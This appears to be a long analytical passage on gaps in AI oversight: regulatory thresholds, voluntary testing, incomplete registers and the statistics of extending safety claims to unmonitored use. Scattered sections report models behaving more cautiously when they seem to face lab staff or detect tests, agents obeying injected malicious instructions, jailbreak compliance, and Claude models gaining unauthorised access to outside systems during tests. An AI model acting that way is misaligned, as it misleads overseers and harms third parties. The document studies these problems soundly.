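Companies that modify someone else's model are mostly exempt in the EU. The Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and it expects most modifications to fall below that. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Retraining an open-weight model to stop it refusing harmful requests takes only a tiny fraction of that.

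Compute limits also become less accurate over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The EU and California have partial remedies. The European Commission can designate a model that used less computing power as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

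The Commission can use its power only if somebody notices the model. It can also exempt a model above the limit if the developer persuades it that the model is not dangerous. Most models outside the EU's safety rules are probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, but a few may have received exemptions, and some may be more capable than EU regulators realise.

Even developers covered by the state laws do not have to be audited. New York's original law required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. Cooley notes that the amended law dropped this requirement, which California never had. New York will, however, publish a list of the large developers that register. The bill, as published by the New York State Senate, applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. It defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental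 organisation, which excludes government agencies that train their own models.

### Limits by product

Compute limits apply to models, but the EU also regulates products according to what people use them for. A company that uses a chatbot to draft a job advert has few duties under these rules. If it uses the same model to rank applicants, the system counts as "high-risk", however small the model is.

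Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet, because amendments in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

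Even then, systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A provider may also exclude its own system in a listed field by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents before a person reads them. Providers have a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, so an overseer can't assume that all the systems they exclude are harmless.

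Smaller companies also face lighter requirements. The Decoder reports reduced registration and documentation for businesses with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists wider exemptions for "small mid-cap" companies among the main changes. A recruitment software company of that size could screen millions of applicants a year. With lighter registration, regulators also know less about which systems exist.

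### The White House accord

The US federal government has no comparable law and has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

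In *‘This is a start’*, Stan (2026) reports that the accord was one page long and contained no penalties or timetable. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it. The companies set dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to a board review is weaker. The companies "will aim to" hold it by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

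Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. In January the White House could truthfully announce that all six signatories had an auditor, before any auditor had examined a model.

The scope of the audits is also unsettled. Krywko wrote in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard existed for a rigorous audit of an AI developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. He also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, or that role's work goes unchecked. If the signatories can choose undemanding auditors, the accord could end up like TRUSTe,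 whose easily obtained certificates went disproportionately to untrustworthy websites.

Models may also behave better for auditors than for customers. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an auditor using an employee's account could get slightly safer answers than a customer would.

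Microsoft and Amazon sent executives to the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither signed. The accord also does not cover any foreign developers, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models, or any smaller American ones. The customers who build products on the signatories' models made no promises either.

### Who submits models for testing

Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it joined Google DeepMind and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, in agreements to give CAISI access to models for testing. NIST announced the agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving CAISI such access. Meta and Nvidia were not among those five companies, although both later signed the accord. An overseer who sorted developers into willing and unwilling would therefore classify some of them differently depending on which list it used.

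Some developers may be missing from AI tests because nobody invited them. The White House showed its unpublished testing framework only to selected companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely excluded from those conversations. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. A small developer cannot easily prepare for a test whose rules it has not seen, and its absence from the results would not be evidence of its attitude to safety.

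The developers that volunteer for testing are mostly large American companies with safety teams, valuable reputations and government customers, all of which could make them more careful than other developers. They also build the most capable models, so their products could be more dangerous. Voluntary tests cannot separate these effects because there are few results from other developers for comparison.

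Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a government can download and test them without asking the developer. CAISI has done this with Chinese models whose developers never volunteered them for testing.

### How much is missing from registers and posted audits?

The limits and promises determine what overseers are supposed to see. A few studies have measured how much of it they do see.

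In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that it had asked 70 organisations about AI in Dutch central government and found 433 systems, including experiments. About 5 per cent of them, or roughly 22, appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Registration was not compulsory at the time, so most of the omissions broke no rule.

The Dutch count shows that the register was very incomplete, but not that the missing systems were worse. A police force might leave out a system to protect its investigations, while another office might not have registered a harmless letter-sorting tool yet. To find out whether the missing systems were worse, someone would have to compare registered systems with a sample of unregistered ones. The count also relied on the organisations' own reports, which may have missed some systems.

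New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must commission a yearly audit for racial and sex bias, post a summary online, and post a notice telling applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

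The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues chose their title because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

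The posted audits could still make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Posting an audit is riskier for an employer if it found a large gap between racial groups, because rejected applicants could use the figures in a lawsuit. The employer could instead stop using the tool, or decide that the law never applied. The study's count does not show how often this happens.

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report in December 2025 on New York City's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had detected about 6 per cent of them.

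The department missed these problems in companies it had already examined, so wider coverage alone would not have helped. It had also relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know how an employer's software ranked them, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

In the 2025 index of AI agents by Staufer and colleagues, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. The researchers did not test the agents, so the index does not show whether agents with less public safety information were less safe.

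None of these studies directly compares the safety of the missing cases with that of the visible ones. The Comptroller's check comes closest because it re-examined cases instead of counting documents, but it covered only 32 companies and did not confirm any violations.

### Open-weight models on private machines

When a customer uses a model through its developer's website, the developer can log the conversation, block a request or close the account. When somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can do none of these things. It doesn't know what the user asks, whether the user has removed the model's safeguards, or how many copies exist. Download counts reveal little about use, since one download may sit unused while another serves a whole company. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make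 anyone install it.

Some use of open-weight models can still be observed, because many customers run them through cloud companies, which can keep records. Use is hardest to observe when the models run on private hardware.

Tests of the published models give some idea of what those copies can do. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

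This is evidence that some models that developers don't volunteer for testing differ from those they do. But the models were current more than a year ago, and DeepSeek is only one company, so the results may not apply to other Chinese developers. CAISI is also part of a government that competes with China over AI, although that does not make its measurements wrong.

The 86-point gap may also matter less on private machines than in a public chatbot, because a determined user can retrain almost any open-weight model, from any country, to stop refusing requests. Weak safeguards matter more for ordinary users, such as a small business whose agent follows instructions in a malicious email.

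The danger from an unrestricted copy depends on its abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most capable American models by an average of about seven months since 2023. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. If that lag still holds, an ability that worries testers in a new American model could be available on private machines within a year, without the monitoring that the American company relied on when it judged the release safe.

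Little is known about who runs models privately. A hospital may do so because patients' records must not leave the building, and a fraudster may do so because no provider can close their account. Both would be choosing it so that no outsider can read what they type. The hospital's use could be safer than the average chatbot conversation and the fraudster's much worse, so knowing only that this use is private is not enough to tell whether including it would raise or lower an estimate of how safe AI use is.

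### Use that contracts keep private

Customers' choices can also keep their use of a service out of the developer's own studies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is among the largest studies of chatbot use, but it covers only consumer accounts and leaves out people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations. An estimate of how often people use AI for medical or legal work based on this study would miss the hospitals and law firms that pay for business accounts.

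The simulations by Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, who usually insist that the developer keep their data confidential. Researchers respect that confidentiality.

Monitoring for misuse can be limited too. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved business customers "zero data retention", under which the company does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Automated filters can still check each request as it arrives, but the company cannot review past conversations when a new kind of misuse comes to light, or look for a pattern that appears only across many harmless-looking requests.

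The stakes are probably higher in confidential traffic than in other traffic. Banks and hospitals ask for zero retention because their data are sensitive, and a mistake there can do more harm than one in everyday use. These customers also tend to have lawyers, security staff and regulators, which may deter deliberate misuse. The developer's logs may therefore underrepresent serious errors but not deliberate misuse, so estimates of the two would need different corrections.

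### Do exempt companies pose less risk?

The California legislature explained the exemptions in the law itself, saying it wanted to learn about risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This is reasonable for the harms the law addresses. A model that can't give expert help with a biological weapon is not a catastrophic danger in that respect, even if its developer is careless. A few large developers also serve most users, so covering them captures much of the exposure.

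But the argument holds only for a time. In the same text, the legislature warns that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new laws may then be needed. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, models behind the frontier trail it by only months. Developers who have never submitted a model for testing would by now be able to match the frontier models of early 2026, while the limit of 10^26 operations would be unchanged.

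Oversight of some models could also shift risk to exempt ones. For example, if a monitored chatbot refuses to help people commit fraud, some of them might get that help from an open-weight model instead.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the chatbot | 500 | 900 |
| Helped by the chatbot | 500 | 100 |
| Helped by an open-weight model | 167 | 300 |
| Helped in total | 667 | 400 |

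The company's logs would show that stronger safeguards prevented 400 frauds, when the true number was 267. The safeguards are still worth having, because displacement would cancel the benefit entirely only if everyone who was refused went elsewhere and succeeded. The share who do so is very hard to measure, because people who switch disappear from one company's records without appearing in anyone else's.

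Companies, as well as users, might move outside the scope of the rules. French employers declared 49 workers to stay under a limit of 50, and an AI developer could likewise stop training just short of 10^26 operations or distil a large model into a small one. For now, the limits probably change few decisions by the leading developers, who gain far more from a better model than they would save by avoiding a transparency report. A developer that would only just exceed the limit has more reason to stay below it.

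The argument for exempting small developers is weakest for everyday harms. A small company's hiring tool may unfairly reject older applicants whether it took 10^20 operations to train or 10^26, and the company's revenue is no better a guide to the tool's fairness. The EU's product rules would in principle cover such a tool, but only from December 2027. Until then, applicants in Europe will have to rely mainly on older laws against discrimination, which help only those who can find out why they were turned down.

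## How far can a safety claim reach beyond the systems observed?

A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that harm from a population of systems is below some level. Most claims rest partly on observation and partly on an assumption about the cases nobody examined. A few formulas can separate the two and show how much of the claim depends on the assumption.

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in a month. The company monitors 9 million of them and finds no harm. The other million belong to business customers whose contracts don't let the company keep records. The company wants to claim that its agents rarely cause harm.

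### What a clean record proves

Let *n* be the number of monitored tasks and *r* the chance that each one causes harm. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance is 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20, so 3/*n* is a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate, a result known as the rule of three.

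The limit for 9 million clean tasks is 1 harmful task in 3 million. If the company had found one harmful task, the numerator would be 4.7 instead of 3, and the limit would be about 1 in 1.9 million.

The rule depends on the number of independent observations, which may be far smaller than the number of tasks. Suppose the 9 million tasks came from 3,000 customers, each of whom uses the agents in a single way that is either always harmful or always harmless. The company then has only 3,000 independent observations, so its limit is 1 customer in 1,000.

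The rule also assumes that the monitor catches every harmful task. If the monitor catches only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*), so the limit doubles if it catches half. A clean record gives no information about *d*, so the company has to measure it some other way.

Even when both conditions hold, the limit applies only to tasks like the monitored ones, not to the business customers' million tasks.

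### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

For some harms, even a rate of 1 in 3 million is too high. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) studied how much testing it would take to show that software almost never fails. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

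Their calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the observer starts with no idea what that rate is. If the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 99,000. For it to have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer must first see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

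Fixing faults during testing improves software less and less as testing goes on. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later fixes remove faults that rarely cause failures. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before a change is weaker evidence about the software after it. The same problem arises whenever a developer updates an AI model.

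Other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products, can add to test results, but it has to be very strong when the claim covers far more hours than the test. For example, if an observer can test a system for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, they must essentially have believed this before the test began.

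In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that this message still held after 20 years. They denied having set any fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the test itself could be trusted.

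That shift matters for AI because developers can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete a billion hours of testing in about six weeks. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the test cannot reveal the failure, for instance because the model recognises the test and behaves well, no number of clean runs can remove that doubt.

### What the data alone imply about everything

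To extend the claim to all 10 million tasks, let *f* be the coverage, *p* the harm rate among monitored tasks and *u* the rate among unmonitored ones. The overall rate *q* is then their weighted average:

*q* = *fp* + (1 − *f*)*u*

The company knows *f* and can estimate *p*, but it has no data on *u*. If it assumes nothing about *u*, then *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate must lie between *fp* and *fp* + (1 − *f*). This range has width 1 − *f*, the share of the population that nobody observed. Manski first proposed such bounds in 1989 and explains the reasoning behind them in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

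In the city where an overseer monitored 60 of 100 AI deployments and found 6 harmful ones, the bounds are 6 and 46 per cent. The true rates in the three possible cities, 7, 10 and 18 per cent, all fall between them. For the company with 9 million clean tasks, the bounds are roughly 0 and 10 per cent. The data alone cannot rule out that all one million unmonitored tasks caused harm.

More data of the same kind would not help extend a safety claim to unobserved systems. As Manski points out, a larger sample brings more missing cases as well as more observed ones.

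### Adding an assumption about the remainder

Almost nobody would believe that every unmonitored task was harmful. The company can use a more reasonable assumption, provided that it states it openly. One way is to assume that the unmonitored rate is at most *k* times the limit for monitored tasks, so that *u* is no more than *k* × 3/*n*. The limit on the overall rate is then

[*f* + (1 − *f*)*k*] × 3/*n*

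The table gives the result for 10 million tasks at two levels of coverage, again with no harm found.

| | 90% monitored (9 million) | 10% monitored (1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for monitored tasks | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| Harmful tasks per 10 million if *k* = 1 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Harmful tasks per 10 million if *k* = 10 | 6.3 | 273 |
| Harmful tasks per 10 million if *k* = 100 | 36 | 2,703 |
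| Upper bound with no assumption | 1 million | 9 million |

Raising *k* from 1 to 10 less than doubles the limit at 90 per cent coverage, because *k* applies to only a tenth of the tasks, but multiplies it by nine at 10 per cent coverage. High coverage therefore makes a claim less sensitive to a bad guess about *k*. At *k* = 100, however, the unmonitored tenth accounts for 92 per cent of the limit even at 90 per cent coverage.

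Setting *k* to 1 assumes that the unmonitored tasks are no more dangerous than the monitored ones. Companies implicitly make this assumption whenever they quote a rate from their logs as the rate for their product. It would follow if data were missing at random, but Manski says this is rarely credible when researchers observe a population instead of running an ideal experiment.

### How a small correlation distorts a large sample

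When overseers do find harm, they need to know how far the observed rate may be from the true one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error:

*p* − *q* = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being observed and being harmful. It is negative if harmful tasks are less likely to be monitored. The second term depends only on coverage and shrinks to zero as coverage approaches 100 per cent. The third, *σ* (sigma), is the standard deviation of harm, which measures how much harm varies across tasks. When each task is either harmful or harmless, *σ* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

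Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 is harmful, so *σ* is about 0.0316, and that the correlation is −0.01. If coverage falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, the middle term rises from 1/3 to 3, and the error changes from about −0.1 per 1,000 to about −0.95 per 1,000.

| Out of 10 million tasks, 10,000 of them harmful | 90% coverage | 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks found | about 8,050 | about 52 |
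| Reported rate per 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Rate among unmonitored tasks per 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Unmonitored rate divided by reported rate | 2.2 | 21 |
| Random sample that would be equally accurate | 90,000 tasks | 1,100 tasks |

An overseer who monitored a million tasks would report a twentieth of the true rate, and a random sample of about 1,100 tasks would give an equally accurate estimate. Random selection from 10 million tasks typically produces a correlation of around 0.0003, positive or negative, which is about a thirtieth of the one in the example.

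Correlations involving rare harms are always small, so a correlation of −0.01 can still reflect strong avoidance. At 10 per cent coverage, the most negative value possible here is −0.0105, which would mean that the monitors saw no harmful tasks. The second column therefore describes extreme avoidance, with only 0.5 per cent of the harmful tasks monitored, while the first describes mild avoidance, with 81 per cent monitored.

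High coverage does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the rate of harmful tasks. If harmful tasks are half as likely as harmless ones to be monitored, the overseer will report about half the true rate whether coverage is 10 or 90 per cent. But at 90 per cent coverage, more than half of all harmful tasks would have to fall in the unmonitored tenth, and an overseer may be able to rule that out.

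Meng's formula is pure algebra, so it holds however the cases came to be observed, as long as the recorded values are correct. But *ρ* depends on the unobserved cases, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that researchers cannot estimate it from the sample alone. They can calculate it only with an independent measurement of the whole population.

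### Three surveys of vaccination

American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are such a case, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with that count.

| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
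| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The 95 per cent margin around the Axios-Ipsos estimate included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margin was too narrow to see on a graph, and its estimate was far from the CDC figure. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

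Part of the error came from who answered. People without a university degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points. Its organisers did not correct for education or race. But the Census survey did correct for both and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points, so the people who answered must also have differed from those who did not in some way its organisers had not corrected for. Political views and living in the countryside are plausible explanations. An AI company that adjusts its logs for country and type of customer could likewise fail to adjust for the factor that matters most.

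The two large surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if each person's willingness to answer never changed. Vaccination depended mainly on eligibility at first and more on personal choice later, and personal choice may have been more closely linked to answering surveys. The bias in AI monitoring could likewise grow with no change in who is monitored, for example if a new model becomes dangerous only in the kinds of task that customers keep private.

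The organisers of the Facebook survey had advised people to use it for comparisons between places, groups and dates rather than for exact levels. The evidence on whether it was reliable for comparisons is mixed. Its ranking of states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March but much better in May, even though its overall error had grown. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that Meng's framework accounts only for sampling bias, and so can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Bradley and colleagues accept that their measure also picks up other errors, such as those caused by question wording. That makes it harder to identify what caused the surveys' errors, but the large surveys were still far from the CDC's count.

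Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure, so a small survey isn't necessarily more accurate. Axios-Ipsos probably did better because it recruited carefully. It recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to those who had none.

### Are worst-case bounds too wide to use?

The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the resulting margins of error were too wide to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often fail to show even whether the treatment helps or harms.

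Manski replies that if the bounds are wide, researchers should accept that the data do not support a stronger conclusion. Stronger assumptions give narrower results that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off he calls "The Law of Decreasing Credibility". He recommends starting with the bounds that need no doubtful assumption and then adding assumptions one at a time, so readers can see what each contributes. A critic who rejects *k* = 10 can still use the rest of the company's analysis.

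Wide bounds can also be enough for a decision. Suppose monitoring the remaining tasks would cost $1 million and prevent between nothing and $5 million of harm. Paying for it wastes $1 million if there was no harm to prevent, while not paying leaves the company $4 million worse off than it could have been if the harm is at the top of the range. Manski favours a rule called minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, so the company should pay. The rule is less helpful when the worst case is absurd, because almost any precaution would look worthwhile if the company had to plan for a million harmful tasks. Cochran's objection is therefore a good reason to look for a credible *k*, but not to go back to assuming that *k* is 1.

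### Choosing and defending a value of *k*

A company can start by working out how large *k* would have to be to make its claim false. Suppose it claims that fewer than 1 task in 100,000 is harmful. With 9 million clean tasks and 90 per cent coverage, the overall limit stays below that level unless *k* exceeds 291. At that value, the unmonitored tasks would have a harm rate of about 1 in 10,300, or 97 harmful tasks in the million. People who know the business customers can judge whether 97 harmful tasks is plausible more easily than they can judge a ratio of 291.

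Measured differences between other examined and unexamined groups can help. The ratios below come from studies of very different subjects.

| Comparison | Ratio | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy websites: no TRUSTe seal against seal | 0.5 | Edelman |
| Particle pollution: unmonitored days against monitored days | 1.02 | Zou |
| Injuries: uninspected companies against inspected ones | 1.1 | Levine and colleagues |
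| Corrected accounts: no audit opinion against audit opinion | 1.5 | Compliance Week |
| Agents obeying malicious instructions: DeepSeek model against American models | 12 | CAISI |
| "Calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4: real use against simulation | 21 | Williams and colleagues |

On this evidence, a *k* of 10 is cautious for many everyday harms, but not all. The two largest ratios are the only ones about AI models, though one of them is atypical because it was the worst prediction in its study. The list also has a selection problem, since it includes only groups that somebody managed to measure, and groups that nobody can measure may differ more. The ratios are for fairly common problems, so they offer little guidance on rare catastrophes.

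Using a single *k* for all the unmonitored tasks can be needlessly crude. Suppose 950,000 of them are ordinary office work, for which the company can justify a *k* of 2, and the other 50,000 run with safeguards switched off, so it uses 100. The overall limit is then about 5.3 harmful tasks per 10 million, compared with 36 if it had used 100 for everything. The 50,000 tasks are only 0.5 per cent of the total but account for almost a third of the limit, so the company should probably investigate them first.

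The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one such group of conversations ran without these filters for eleven months. The lack of filters does not show that any contractor sought help with a weapon, and contractors may be less likely to do so than the public. But a claim based on what the filters catch in other conversations would need a separate, justified *k* for these.

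For some harms, any fixed *k* is misleading. With *k* held at 10, monitoring ten times as many consumer tasks cuts the limit for the business customers' tasks by a factor of ten, even though nobody has looked at them. This is reasonable if harm in both groups has the same cause, such as a training fault that would show up everywhere, but not if fraudsters choose certain accounts because the company keeps no records of them. With fraud like this, the company should put a direct limit on *u*. If it assumes that at most 1 unmonitored task in 10,000 is harmful, the overall limit is about 103 per 10 million. The assumption accounts for 100 of those, so more monitoring of the other tasks would barely change the limit.

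### One model, one company or a whole industry

The same 9 million clean tasks support much weaker claims about larger populations of tasks. Suppose one model did all 9 million, the company's other models did another 10 million without monitoring, and the whole industry did 200 million.

| Population | Coverage | Upper bound with no assumption | Limit if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitored tasks | 100% | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3 million |
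| The model | 90% | 10% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| The company | 45% | 55% | 1 in 500,000 |
| The industry | 4.5% | 95.5% | 1 in 310,000 |

Extending the claim from the company to the industry looks easy in the last column only because *k* stays at 10. That assumption is modest for customers who use the same model under different contracts, but bold for other companies, whose models may have weaker safeguards and whose staff may never have tested them.

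For a claim about companies, the number of independent observations is the number of companies examined. If auditors examined six AI developers chosen at random and found no serious failure at any of them, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of developers with serious failures would be 39 per cent. (With so few cases, 3/*n* is too rough an approximation.) Reading a billion logs at each company instead of a thousand would not lower this limit. The six companies that signed the White House accord were not chosen at random, so an audit of all six would not support even this weak claim about other developers.

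Claims about future models face a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded all *n* times it was used. Someone who began with no idea how reliable the method was should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight safe models, the chance that the ninth is safe would be 90 per cent. They consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

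### What published AI safety claims cover

Anthropic has published a series of claims about the risk that its models cause a catastrophe, and the models covered have changed from one claim to the next. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first rated the risk as "very low but not negligible" from use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 inside and outside the company, and extended that conclusion to future models within a stated scope. In February 2026, it gave the same rating in a report that focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model and the one its staff used most.

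Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and deals with other models separately. It divides its conclusion into smaller claims, several of which concern parts of the population that are hard to observe. One is that severe hidden faults are unlikely in the new models, given experience with earlier Anthropic models. This is the argument from past success that Littlewood and Strigini examined, though the report also relies on other evidence, including tests of the models themselves. Another claim is that catastrophic harm is unlikely to come from use outside the company compared with use inside it, which amounts to a *k* below 1 for outside use.

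Anthropic's Risk Report covers only Anthropic, so a reader can't apply its rating to AI in general. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) did not widen that scope, because it relied on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only that document can find gaps in the argument but cannot find incidents that the company missed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

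In August the rating rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, repeats the higher rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Those disclosures are a second kind of safety claim, about how often something went wrong in a given set of records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. That set contained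 a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The company then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Dividing incidents by records gives about 1 in 47,000 for the first search and 1 in 120 million for the last, but the models had not become safer between the two searches. Most of the added records showed no sign of internet access, and a model without it can't break into an outside company. The first search's total is therefore much closer to the number of records in which such an incident could have happened.

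The reassurance from the larger scan depends on its detection rate. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a scan that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four one time in 20. The four may also be unusually alike, because they all happened in tests that the same outside partner built with the same kind of set-up mistake. The assessment also leaves out an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

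The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated that model's risk as very low in February, six months before it found the incident, so the rating was based on a record that was missing a relevant case. This does not prove that the rating was wrong, because the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

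## How can overseers learn about systems they do not observe?

To measure *k* rather than guess it, an overseer needs evidence from outside the group of cases it normally examines. Sometimes it can directly examine a few cases outside that group. If not, it can compare sources that miss different cases, or use an event that reveals hidden cases.

### Mixing random and targeted audits

An overseer with a complete list of systems can give each one some chance of being audited, and a higher chance to those that look dangerous. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, 30 of the 100 with the highest risk scores were harmful, as were 20 of the other 900. Suppose the overseer audits 50 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, choosing at random within each group. On average, it will find 15 harmful deployments in the first group and 1 in the second. Each deployment had a 1 in 2 chance of being audited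 in the first group and a 1 in 20 chance in the second, so the overseer counts each of the 15 twice and the other one 20 times. The estimate is 30 + 20 = 50, which is the true total.

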